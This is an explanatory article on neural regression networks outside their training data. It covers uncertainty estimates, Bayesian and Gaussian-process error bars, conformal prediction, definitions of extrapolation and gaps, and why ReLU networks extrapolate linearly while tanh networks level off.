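# How neural regression models behave outside their training range

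## Regression networks and their error bars

A regression network is a neural network that predicts a number, such as the strength of a concrete mix from its recipe and age, or the output of a power plant from the weather. An engineer fits the network to examples with known answers, which cover only some of the conditions that can arise. The region of input space these examples come from is the training range. A prediction beyond the outer edge of the data is an extrapolation, and a gap is a region without data between regions that have data. The network returns a number for inputs in any of these regions. It can also return an error bar, which is a standard deviation or an interval that indicates how far the number is likely to be from the truth.

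A regression network's error bar can stay narrow where its prediction is badly wrong. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, generated 500 points from the curve y = x sin x, with inputs between 0 and 10 and random noise that grew with x. They trained one network to output the mean of y at each input and another to output its variance. The predicted mean followed the true curve almost perfectly inside the training range but was poor outside it, and the predicted variance did not rise there. The variance was also too small inside the range. The true curve swings more and more widely beyond the data, reaching −11 at x = 11 and almost 14 at x = 14, so a user who trusted a narrow error bar there could be far off.

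In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers on sin x between −π and π. Its average error, as a percentage of the average size of the true values, was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% between π and 3π. A function that returned zero everywhere would have an error of 100%, so the network did worse than that outside its training range. The experiment included no error bars, but it shows that a close fit inside the training range is little evidence of accuracy outside it.

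### What a network computes

A network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. With one input and one hidden layer of H units, it has the form

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\varphi(w_j x + b_j)$$

Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight w, adds b, and passes the result through a fixed function φ. The network then takes a sum of the units' outputs, weighted by v, and adds c. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next. Two common choices for φ are ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input for positive ones, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends.

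The activation function φ strongly affects what a network predicts outside the data. A ReLU network with one input draws a chain of straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off, and beyond the outermost kink it continues along the last segment indefinitely. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes this to the lack of training points there to prompt further segments. A tanh network instead approaches a constant once all its units have levelled off.

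Training usually sets the weights by minimising the squared error, the sum of (y − f(x))² over the training points. It starts from random weights, computes how the sum changes with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats this thousands of times. Because the sum includes only the training inputs, two sets of weights can have the same squared error but give quite different values at an input far from the training data, and minimising the error does not favour either.

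Squared error also yields a single number per input and no error bar, as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They use a network with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and treat each target as a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and variance. Training then minimises, for each point,

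$$\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

A larger variance raises the first term and shrinks the second. For a given error, their sum is smallest when σ² equals the squared error, so the variance output learns to approximate the typical squared error around each training input.

The variance output works as an estimate of scatter where there is data, but it has two weaknesses. First, a large enough network can pass through every training point exactly, noise included. The errors then shrink to zero and the loss drives the variances to zero too, which *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) calls variance overfitting. Second, there are no errors to learn from away from the data, and the variance output extrapolates by straight lines or constants, like any other network output. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026)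 contrasts this "predicted" variance with a "deduced" one, which comes from the spread of predictions across many plausible sets of weights, and finds that the deduced variance behaves better. Deducing a variance requires some way to determine which sets of weights are plausible.

### Noise uncertainty and function uncertainty

Noise uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is scatter in the target that more data would not remove. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Repeated readings differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make any single reading less noisy. Function uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which function is right, and more data would reduce it.

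The sine wave illustrates function uncertainty. Between −π and π, sin x and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial differ by less than 1.1%, as Aguilar and colleagues note, and with a little noise on the data nobody could tell which function had produced them. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. More points inside the original interval would help only slowly to distinguish the two functions, whereas a few points just beyond its edge would be enough.

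The line between noise and function uncertainty depends on the model. If a sensor drifts with temperature and the network does not receive the temperature, the drift looks like noise. Adding temperature as an input lets the network learn much of the drift. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. The split is still useful here because, when the noise is the same everywhere, a correct error bar can widen outside the data only if function uncertainty grows.

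Bayesian inference makes function uncertainty computable. It begins with a prior, a probability for every possible set of weights w before seeing the data. A common choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The data D then update the prior by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The result, on the left, is the posterior. It gives high probability to weights that were reasonable beforehand and that also fit the data. To predict at a new input x\*, one averages the predictions of all sets of weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

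$$p(y_*\mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_*\mid x_*, w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

This average is the predictive distribution, the model's full probability distribution for the target at that input. An error bar summarizes this distribution.

The obstacle is p(D), which requires a sum over every possible set of weights. No formula exists for this sum in an ordinary network, so practical methods approximate the posterior, and the approximation itself may make the error bars too narrow. For small networks, researchers can check an approximation against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws repeated samples from the posterior. HMC treats the negative log of the posterior as a landscape in which probable weights lie low, gives the current weights a random push, and simulates how they would roll. It then accepts or rejects the result to correct for errors in the simulation. With enough samples HMC converges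 on the exact posterior, but each simulated path needs many passes over the whole dataset, which makes it impractical for most large problems. Gillis and Trappenberg report that studies using HMC on full datasets found that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the HMC results.

The Gaussian process is a different kind of reference. It skips the weights and places a prior directly on functions, through a kernel k(x, x′) that says how strongly the values at two inputs are related. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² the posterior then has an exact formula, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) set out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*. The variance of the function at x\* is

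$$k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

where K holds the kernel values between training inputs and k\* those between the training inputs and x\*. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the part that the data remove. Take a single training point, a noise variance of 0.04, and a kernel exp(−d²/2) that falls with the distance d between inputs. The function variance is about 0.04 at the training point, 0.65 at distance 1 and practically 1, the full prior value, at distance 3. So with a kernel of this type the error bar widens away from the data automatically. How fast and how far it widens is an assumption built into the kernel, and may be a wrong one.

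### Splitting the variance

For any set of weighted models, the law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*) = \mathbb{E}_w[\sigma_w^2(x_*)] + \mathrm{Var}_w[\mu_w(x_*)]$$

The first term averages the models' predicted noise variances. The second is the variance of their means, which measures how much their predictions differ and serves as the function uncertainty.

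Suppose five models predict 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 at some input. Their average is 1.0. The deviations are 0, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, the squares add up to 0.10, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.02. If each model also states a noise variance of 0.04, the total is 0.06. The standard deviation is then about 0.245, and a 95% interval under a Gaussian runs from roughly 0.52 to 1.48. (Dividing by four, as statisticians do when estimating a variance from a sample, would give 0.025 for the disagreement. The formula for an equal mixture of five models divides by five.)

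The calculation doesn't use the true value. If the true value at this input were 3, all five models would be wrong by about 2, or eight times the calculated standard deviation. In this formula, agreement between models counts as certainty, whether they agree because the data constrain them or because they extrapolate in the same way.

### Scoring the prediction and the error bar

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth on test data. It measures only the predictions, so doubling or halving all of a model's error bars doesn't change its RMSE.

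Coverage is the share of test values that fall inside the intervals, and for 95% intervals it should be close to 95%. Haußmann and colleagues checked it on a one-dimensional problem for four methods: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian network with an approximate posterior, a set of networks trained with a term that pushes them apart, and a network with conformal intervals (explained below). All four had coverage close to the target inside the training range, but clearly missed it when the test points included some outside that range.

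Coverage should be reported with interval width, because an interval wide enough to include every possible value always covers the true one. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports Gaussian process intervals that reached full coverage by becoming twice as wide as the range of the target.

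Test log-likelihood scores the prediction and the error bar together. It is the average log of the probability density that the model gave to the true test values, in units of nats when the logarithm is natural, and higher is better. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, one test value y contributes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - \log\sigma - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the error is 1 and the stated standard deviation is 0.1, the three terms are −0.92, +2.30 and −50, which sum to about −48.6 nats. With a stated standard deviation of 1, the terms for the same error are −0.92, 0 and −0.5, which sum to about −1.4 nats. The table also includes a small error for comparison.

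| Stated standard deviation | Error of 0.1 | Error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9 nats | −48.6 nats |
| 1 | −0.9 nats | −1.4 nats |

The narrow error bar scores about 1.8 nats higher than the wide one when the prediction is good, and about 47 nats lower when it is bad, so one confident miss cancels the gain from about 26 accurate predictions. Log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true distribution gets the best expected score. When comparing imperfect models, however, a higher score does not guarantee a better estimate of function uncertainty.

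### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets the width of intervals from observed errors and works with any model. The user sets aside some calibration data, trains the model on the rest, and records the absolute error on each calibration point. With 99 calibration points and a target of 95%, the 95th smallest error becomes the half-width of every interval. The guarantee of at least 95% coverage rests on exchangeability, which means that the calibration points and the test point could swap places without changing their joint probability. The test error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among the errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the noise or the quality of the model, but it holds only on average over test points, not at each input. It also fails for a test point beyond the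 training range, since such a point could not have been among the calibration data. The interval keeps the same width there, however large the error. Lawal and colleagues tested conformal and other methods on seven engineering datasets. With random splits, conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test values on every dataset. On test data from outside the training conditions, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% across the 11 methods that always returned a finite interval, including conformal ones. Weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration points that resemble the test inputs, can restore the guarantee only where the two sets of inputs overlap.

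## Interpolation, gaps and extrapolation

The position of a test input matters for every kind of error bar, not only for conformal intervals. If a network has one input, and its training inputs all fall between −3 and −2 or between 2 and 3, these two intervals make up the training range. A prediction at 2.5, with training points close by on either side, is an interpolation. The region between −2 and 2 is a gap. A prediction at 5 or −4 is an extrapolation.

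Every finite sample leaves space between neighbouring points, so a space counts as a gap only relative to some scale. In a test problem from *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), 20 training inputs fall at random in the intervals [−4, −2] and [2, 4]. Neighbours within an interval are about 0.2 apart on average, while the empty middle is at least 4 wide, about twenty times as much. Whether a space matters also depends on how quickly the function varies. A space of 0.5 does little harm if the function bends only over distances of 10, but a function with a period of 0.5 could complete a whole oscillation there that the data would not show.

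### Four definitions

The simplest definition of interpolation is prediction within the range of the data. *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025), which fits Gaussian processes to particle-physics measurements, accepts only inputs between the lowest and highest measured values, because the fits performed poorly beyond them. For several input variables, it uses the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Equivalently, it is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

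*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) divides the region outside the hull in two. If an engineer has run every test at the same pressure, the data lie in a flat slice of the input space. Ord calls predicting for more extreme temperatures at that pressure extrapolation, because those points are still in the slice, and predicting for a new pressure, outside the slice, hyperpolation.

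Definitions based on the support, the region where training inputs can occur (the training range), treat gaps differently. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define interpolation as inference inside the support and extrapolation as inference anywhere else, including in gaps. They make this distinction because ordinary assumptions such as smoothness make inference feasible inside the support, whereas the data distribution does not determine the function at all outside it.

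Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, take the convex hull of the training data's features, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. Suppose this layer has two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The input 3 becomes (3, 0) and −3 becomes (0, 3). In the example with data between −3 and −2 and between 2 and 3, the two entries of every training input's feature pair sum to at least 2, and so do those of any weighted average of these pairs. The input 0 becomes (0, 0), so it lies outside the hull.

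| Input | Range or hull of the inputs | Support | Hull of the two ReLU features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | interpolation | interpolation | interpolation |
| 0 | interpolation | extrapolation | extrapolation |
| 5 | extrapolation | extrapolation | extrapolation |

The definitions differ only in how they classify the gap. Fiedler and Lucia give a more extreme case, in which a network with one input and two features was trained on three points. The features of the three training points fell on a straight line and those of every other input lay off it, so only the training points counted as interpolation.

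The feature definition can also be wrong in the other direction, by classing distant inputs as interpolation. If the only unit is ReLU(3 − x), the inputs 3 and 100 both give a feature of 0, so 100 counts as interpolation however far it is from the data. The features sin x and cos x have a similar effect by design. Aguilar and colleagues point out that these features place every input on a circle that training data from −π to π already cover. Every input is then an interpolation, and whether the prediction can be trusted depends on whether the true function repeats every 2π.

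All four definitions give a yes or no, although an input just outside the hull may be nearly as safe as one inside. Fiedler and Lucia therefore measure degrees of extrapolation with what they call the affine cost. They look for weights ν that add up to one, possibly with negative entries, and that combine the training features into the features of the test point, leaving a residual e. The cost is the smallest possible value of

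$$\lVert\nu\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert e\rVert^2$$

where γ sets the penalty for the residual. Take training inputs at −3, −2, 2 and 3 and allow no residual. With the raw input as the only feature, the cost is 0.60 at the training point 3 and only 0.25 at 0, in the middle of the gap. With the two ReLU units it is 0.85 at 3 and 6.5 at 0. The cost therefore reveals the gap only if the features bend there. (Fiedler and Lucia prove that it equals, up to a factor, the function variance of a network whose last layer alone is Bayesian.)

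A measure based on the hull of the raw inputs cannot detect gaps in the data. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on pesticide mixtures, uses such a measure, from Antonelli and Zigler. For an observed exposure and a hypothetical changed one, it divides the changed point's distance from the hull by the distance between the two points. Antonelli and Zigler treat ratios below 0.1 as minimal extrapolation. The ratio is zero whenever the changed point is inside the hull, although, as the paper notes, parts of the hull may contain no data.

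### Many inputs

With many inputs, most points lie near an edge of the range. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that a given input lies between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.8, and the probability that all d inputs do is 0.8 to the power d. This is 0.64 for two inputs, 0.107 for ten and about 0.01 for twenty. So with ten inputs, nearly nine points in ten are within 0.1 of the limit of at least one input.

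Training points also get farther apart as the number of inputs grows. If 1,000 training points are spread uniformly over the input space, a cube must fill 1/1,000 of the volume to contain one point on average. With one input, that cube covers 0.1% of the range, but with ten inputs it must cover half the range of every input, since 0.5 to the power ten is about 1/1,000. The nearest training point to a new input may then have quite different values of several inputs, so almost the whole input space is like a gap.

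For a related reason, the convex hull stops being a useful boundary in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of the others tends to one if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to zero if it is below. At d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. In the paper's simulations, the relevant d was the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data. Even for data along a single curve, the number of points needed grew exponentially with d if the curve wound through all d dimensions.

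Test points can also lie outside the convex hull of the training data when learned features replace the raw inputs. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and randomly selected some of its 512 features. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. They conclude that a model can generalise well even when almost every test point is an extrapolation, so the hull is a poor guide to accuracy. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) reports that Courrieu proposed the hull in 1994 as the region where a network's output is valid, and that this region may be too conservative when there are many inputs.

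A common alternative is to measure distance. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) calls an uncertainty estimate distance-aware if it rises steadily with the distance from the test point to the nearest training point. The paper tests this by sampling directions and counting how often the uncertainty rises away from the data. This definition covers both gaps and outer regions without needing a boundary between them, but it depends on how distance is measured. For example, an input with no effect on the target adds to the Euclidean distance between points without making the function harder to predict.

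### Should the error bar widen in a gap?

Many researchers require wide error bars in gaps. *NOMU* (2021), for instance, lists growth with distance from the training inputs, including in gaps, among its conditions for a good uncertainty estimate. Röver, Schäfer and Plehn (2024), in *PINNferring the Hubble Function with Uncertainties*, leave the question open. In their view, one can treat a wide gap as extrapolation and expect a large error bar, because there are too few data to show what happens there. Or one can rely on networks interpolating very well, assume that the gap contains no additional features, and accept a small error bar.

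Bayes' rule gives one reason for error bars to widen in gaps between training data. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) fitted a network of 50 tanh units to two separate clusters of points from a noisy sine wave. With HMC, the reference method for small networks, the error bars were narrow at the clusters and wider between them. Many functions allowed by the prior fitted both clusters but differed between them, so a narrow error bar there would have misrepresented the posterior.

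Foong and colleagues also tested real data. They sorted each dataset by one input at a time, removed the middle third and trained on the rest. An ordinary network with a single set of weights has no function uncertainty, so its error bars could not widen in the gap. It scored dozens or hundreds of nats worse than the best Bayesian method on the energy and naval datasets. On the power, protein and wine datasets, it was competitive with the Bayesian methods, which supports the case for trusting predictions inside gaps. The data missing from a gap in one input may not be unusual, and error bars that always widened there would lead users to reject many good predictions.

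Röver and colleagues studied an oscillator with training data only at times 0 to 2 and 7 to 8. One component of its motion is cos(t/√2), which stays above 0.15 in the training data but falls to −1 at about t = 4.4, in the middle of the gap. A smooth curve through the gap would dip, because the component is falling at t = 2 and rising at t = 7. A cubic that matches the values and slopes at both edges reaches −0.67 at t = 4.5, where the true value is −1.00. The cubic has the right shape, but a very narrow error bar around it would miss the true value. In the experiment, an ordinary ensemble fitted the gap poorly and its spread barely covered the error. An ensemble trained with a term that pushes its members apart gave a better prediction and wider error bars.

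The error bar should be wider when the function can change faster. For a Gaussian process with training points at −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 0.04, the kernel exp(−d²/2) gives a function variance of 0.96 at 0, almost the full prior value of 1. With the same data, the kernel exp(−d²/32), which lets the function change only a quarter as fast, gives 0.05. Points inside the clusters on either side of the gap give some evidence about the right kernel, but they would not reveal a resonance or a threshold within the gap.

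Data on both sides of a gap limit the function there, whereas the region beyond the edge has data on only one side. Suppose the function is 0 at x = −2 and x = 2, the two sides of a gap, and its slope is never steeper than 1. At the centre of the gap, the function must lie between −2 and 2. The limits are the same at x = 4, which is 2 beyond the edge, but they widen to −8 and 8 at x = 10. Under such a limit on the slope, the function is no more uncertain at the centre of a gap than it is half the gap's width beyond the edge.

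Log-likelihood penalises a confident wrong prediction far more than a needlessly wide error bar, so an error bar that widens moderately in a gap is the better default unless there is separate evidence that the function is smooth on the scale of the gap.

### Why data inside a window cannot fix the function outside it

Beyond the edge, data on one side alone must carry the prediction. The sine and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial, the earlier example of function uncertainty, show how little such data can settle. The polynomial is

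$$T_9(x) = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. If the inputs are spread evenly, their root mean square difference is about 0.0015. Outside this window, at 3π/2, the sine is −1 and the polynomial is about −0.44. At 2π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

Aguilar and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Let P₁ and P₂ be two functions whose root mean square difference over the training inputs is at most ε. One of them produced n training points, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and a rule T must decide from these points D which one it was. Whatever the rule,

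$$\min_{k\in\{1,2\}}\Pr\left[T(D)=k\right] \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

The left side is the rule's probability of success in the less favourable of the two cases. On the right, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(0) = 0.5, the success rate of guessing by coin toss.

The lower of the two success probabilities is at most their average, so it is enough to bound the average. For fixed inputs, the two functions give Gaussian distributions for the targets with the same spread and different centres. The best possible rule chooses the nearer centre, and its average success probability is Φ(S/2σ), where S² is the sum of the squared differences between the functions at the training inputs. Over random inputs, S² is at most nε² on average. Φ(S/2σ) is an increasing, concave function of S², so its average is at most its value at S² =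 nε², which gives the bound.

With 100 points and a difference of 0.01 noise standard deviations, √n·ε/σ is 0.1 and the bound is Φ(0.05), or about 0.52, so no rule can do much better than guessing. For the sine and the polynomial, a difference of that size corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15. With 10,000 points the bound rises to 0.69, and a success rate of 95% would take at least 108,000 points. The limit applies to every way of choosing a model from data inside the window, including cross-validation and the error on held-out points from the window.

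The bound requires noise that is large compared with ε√n, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their noise-free sine experiment does not meet this requirement. Without noise, a single point where the two functions differ would distinguish them. The difficulty remains, though, because infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points.

They showed the practical effect in 300 trials, also in a regime where the bound gives no useful guarantee. In each trial, cross-validation within the window chose among four sets of input features for data from a sine wave: sine and cosine, polynomials of degree seven, polynomials of degree nine, and the raw input. It chose sine and cosine in 81.3% of trials and one of the polynomial sets in the rest.

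### Data and knowledge that settle the question

A few measurements just outside the training window can tell the two functions apart. With m points there, the best rule for choosing between them is right with probability Φ(√m δ/(2σ)), where δ is the root mean square difference between the functions at those points. At 3π/2 the sine and the polynomial differ by 0.56, so with σ = 0.15 a single measurement there identifies the right function about 97% of the time, compared with at most 52% for the 100 points inside the window. In the experiment with four sets of features, scoring the candidates on a strip just outside the training data selected sine and cosine in every trial.

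If no such data exist, the extra information has to come from an assumption. The most powerful kind fixes the form of the function. For example, a regression on sin x and cos x has only two weights, and two noise-free points determine them. If the true function is a sine with the same period, the fitted function is then correct everywhere. Networks trained on the raw input don't have this assumption built in, and their errors on this pair are large.

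Weaker assumptions give a range of possible values. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that a derivative of the function, such as its slope, is never more extreme outside the support than inside it. The slope of the sine runs from −1 to 1 within the window, and the sine is 0 at π. If the same limits hold further out, the value at 2π lies between −3.14 and 3.14, a range that includes the sine's 0 and excludes the polynomial's 11.9. But if the polynomial were the true function, the slopes inside the window would look almost the same, and the assumption would be false.

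*Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) calculates how accurately one can extrapolate a function from its smoothness alone. The paper assumes that the function is analytic, meaning that near each point it equals its own Taylor series, and that the samples lie between −1 and 1 with errors of at most ε. With enough samples, a suitable polynomial fit has an error of roughly ε to the power α at a point x outside this interval. The exponent α is 1 at the edge and falls to 0 at a distance that depends on the function. For 1/(1 + x²), α is about 0.5 at x = 1.1, about 0.2 at x = 1.25 and 0 at x = 1.41. Sample errors of 0.0001 therefore grow to about 0.01 at x = 1.1 and 0.14 at x = 1.25, before constant factors. The paper proves that no other method can do substantially better.

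A known law can make up for missing measurements. Röver and colleagues trained networks on the oscillator with a penalty for violating its differential equation at 10,000 times spread over the whole period. The networks reproduced the motion extremely well, even where they had little or no measured data. Röver and colleagues do not count this as extrapolation, because the penalty covered those times.

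Building wrong or incomplete knowledge of a function into a network can cause errors outside the training range that tests inside it do not detect. Aguilar and colleagues built a benchmark of periodic functions with several inputs and trained networks on sines and cosines of those inputs. Outside the training range, the error was 0.008 with the exact frequency, 0.258 with a frequency 10% too low, and 0.554 with the raw inputs. Inside the range, the error was 0.004 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the exact one. In a version with four interacting inputs, supplying the correct features for only some of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60 outside the range, compared with 0.35 for raw inputs.

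## What a trained network predicts beyond its data

Most networks receive raw inputs, with no known law or well-chosen feature to help them extrapolate. Their predictions outside the training range depend largely on their activation function.

### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

As the input to a ReLU network moves away from the data in a fixed direction v, the output eventually becomes a straight-line function of the distance t. If the input at distance t is x₀ + tv, each unit in the first hidden layer computes w·(x₀ + tv) + b, which is a straight line in t and crosses zero at most once. After that, the unit's output is either zero or a straight line. Once the first layer has stopped switching, each second-layer unit computes a sum of straight lines, which is also a straight line and crosses zero at most once more. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

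A network with two units shows the effect:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The first unit switches on at 0 and the second at 1. The function rises to 1 and then falls along the line 2 − x. Between 0 and 2 it approximates the half wave sin(πx/2) to within 0.21.

| x | f(x) | sin(πx/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | −8 | 0 |

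No unit switches on or off after x = 1, so the line continues down to −8 at x = 10, where the sine is 0. The line happens to stay within 0.21 of the sine up to x = 3, so a test on points between 2 and 3 would have suggested that the network extrapolates well. A closer fit inside the training range would not improve the prediction at x = 10, because the sine has a slope of −π/2 at the edge of that range, x = 2, and a network that matched this slope there would continue down to about −12.6.

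Every finite ReLU network has a last kink, but this argument does not locate it. The network might follow a curved function far beyond the data before it straightens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result about how soon the straightening happens. Their Theorem 1 concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this idealised setting, the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel. For every direction v there is a constant slope β_v, which depends on the training data, such that for any h > 0

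$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|<\epsilon \quad\text{once } t \text{ is of order } 1/\epsilon$$

The slope of the prediction therefore approaches its final value at a rate of O(1/t), so doubling the distance from the origin roughly halves the remaining deviation.

A rough calculation suggests where this rate comes from. In this regime the weights barely move during training, so the kinks stay near their random starting positions. With one input, a unit's kink is at −b/w, and only units with kinks farther than t from the origin can change the slope beyond that distance. If w and b are independent standard Gaussians, the share of such units is about 2/(πt), which is 6% at t = 10 and 0.6% at t = 100.

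Xu and colleagues also tested networks of finite width, with two or four layers, in more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each network, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded 100 predictions along each one, from the edge of the training region outwards over ten times its range. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction. More than 96% of these fits had an R-squared above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect line. This is strong evidence that the predictions are straight over long distances, but weaker evidence that they straighten right at the edge, because a curve that stays flat for the first tenth of the stretch and then rises at a constant slope would also have an R-squared of 0.997.

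### Which functions a straight line can match

A ReLU network's prediction becomes straight along every direction from the origin, so the network can extrapolate only functions that are close to straight along those directions. Xu and colleagues trained networks on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, with up to eight inputs and 20,000 training points, and the networks failed on all three outside the training range. For x² with data from −1 to 1, a line that leaves the edge with the correct slope of 2 reaches 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The sum of the absolute values of the inputs is not linear, but it is straight along every ray from the origin. Networks extrapolated it correctly, but only with suitable settings.

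Linear functions gave the best results, provided that the training data covered all directions from the origin. Without that coverage, a ReLU network can fit a linear function perfectly on the training data and still extrapolate it wrongly. If the true function is 2x and all training inputs are positive, 2·ReLU(x) has no error on the data, but it gives 0 at x = −5 instead of −10. In the same idealised regime, 2d training points are enough for a network with d inputs to equal the linear function everywhere, if one point lies in each of d perpendicular directions and one lies opposite each of them. For randomly drawn data, Xu and colleagues proved that the prediction converges to the true linear function as the number of points grows, if the training range contains a connected region that every ray from the origin meets.

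Their experiments with finite networks agreed. Errors were small when the training inputs filled a cube around the origin, and much larger when one input was always 0.1 or when some inputs were always positive or always negative. Subtracting the mean from every input and from the target, a routine step in preparing data, can put the origin inside the training region, but it cannot help with an input that never varied, such as a pressure that was the same in every test.

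### Tanh networks level off

Since tanh levels off at −1 and 1, the prediction of a network with one hidden layer and one input approaches

$$c+\sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$$

to the right of the data, and the same expression with a minus sign before the sum to the left. (Units with a weight of exactly zero are constant anyway.) In deeper networks, all later layers become constant once the first one has.

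How soon a tanh network flattens depends on its weights. Since tanh(3) is about 0.995, a unit with w = 1 and b = 0 is practically flat from x = 3, while one with w = 0.1 is still changing at x = 20. The network may therefore follow the trend of the data for some distance before it flattens. Its error then stays bounded if the true function is bounded, like the sine, but grows without limit if the true function does.

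Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well only when the true function was itself a sum of tanh functions and the training range was wide. Similarly, with the quadratic activation x², two-layer networks extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks, whose output is a polynomial of degree eight, did not.

### Periodic activation functions

An activation function with a periodic term may help a network extrapolate a periodic target. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proposes one called Snake, whose simplest form is x + sin²(x). In the paper's experiments, ReLU and tanh networks trained on sin x fitted the training points but did not continue the wave beyond them. The paper proves that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over an unbounded region. The theorem guarantees that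 suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this with Snake networks of 128 hidden units, following the original training procedure. Training often pushed the frequency to its maximum and missed the correct one. When the frequency inside the activation was adjustable, the networks failed even to learn the Snake function. Aguilar and colleagues found something similar with a noise-free periodic function of four inputs. Outside the training range, the error was 0.009 for a network given sines and cosines of the correct frequency, 0.361 for one given raw inputs, and 0.434 for one that had to learn the frequencies. So a periodic network that has to find the period by gradient descent may extrapolate no better than an ordinary one.

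### The 2026 sine experiment

In their sine experiment, Aguilar and colleagues varied both the model and its input features. All models received the same 128 noise-free points from the training window. The first was a tanh network with five hidden layers of 256 units, which they trained from three random starts. The second, TabPFN, is a model for tabular data that was pretrained on many other datasets. It takes the training points together with the test inputs and returns predictions without changing its weights. The third, TimesFM, is a pretrained model for forecasting time series. They ran each model on raw inputs and with sin x and cos x supplied. The table gives the errors between π and 3π, again relative to the average size of the true values.

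| Model | Raw inputs | With sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

The tanh network's predictions on raw inputs followed a smooth curve that eventually levelled off. They missed by about 0.99 on average, roughly what a constant prediction of 1 or −1 would give. The error varied by only about four percentage points between random starts, so one unlucky start does not explain it. TabPFN did worse than any constant between −1 and 1, so its predictions must have left the range of the training targets or moved in the opposite direction to the sine.

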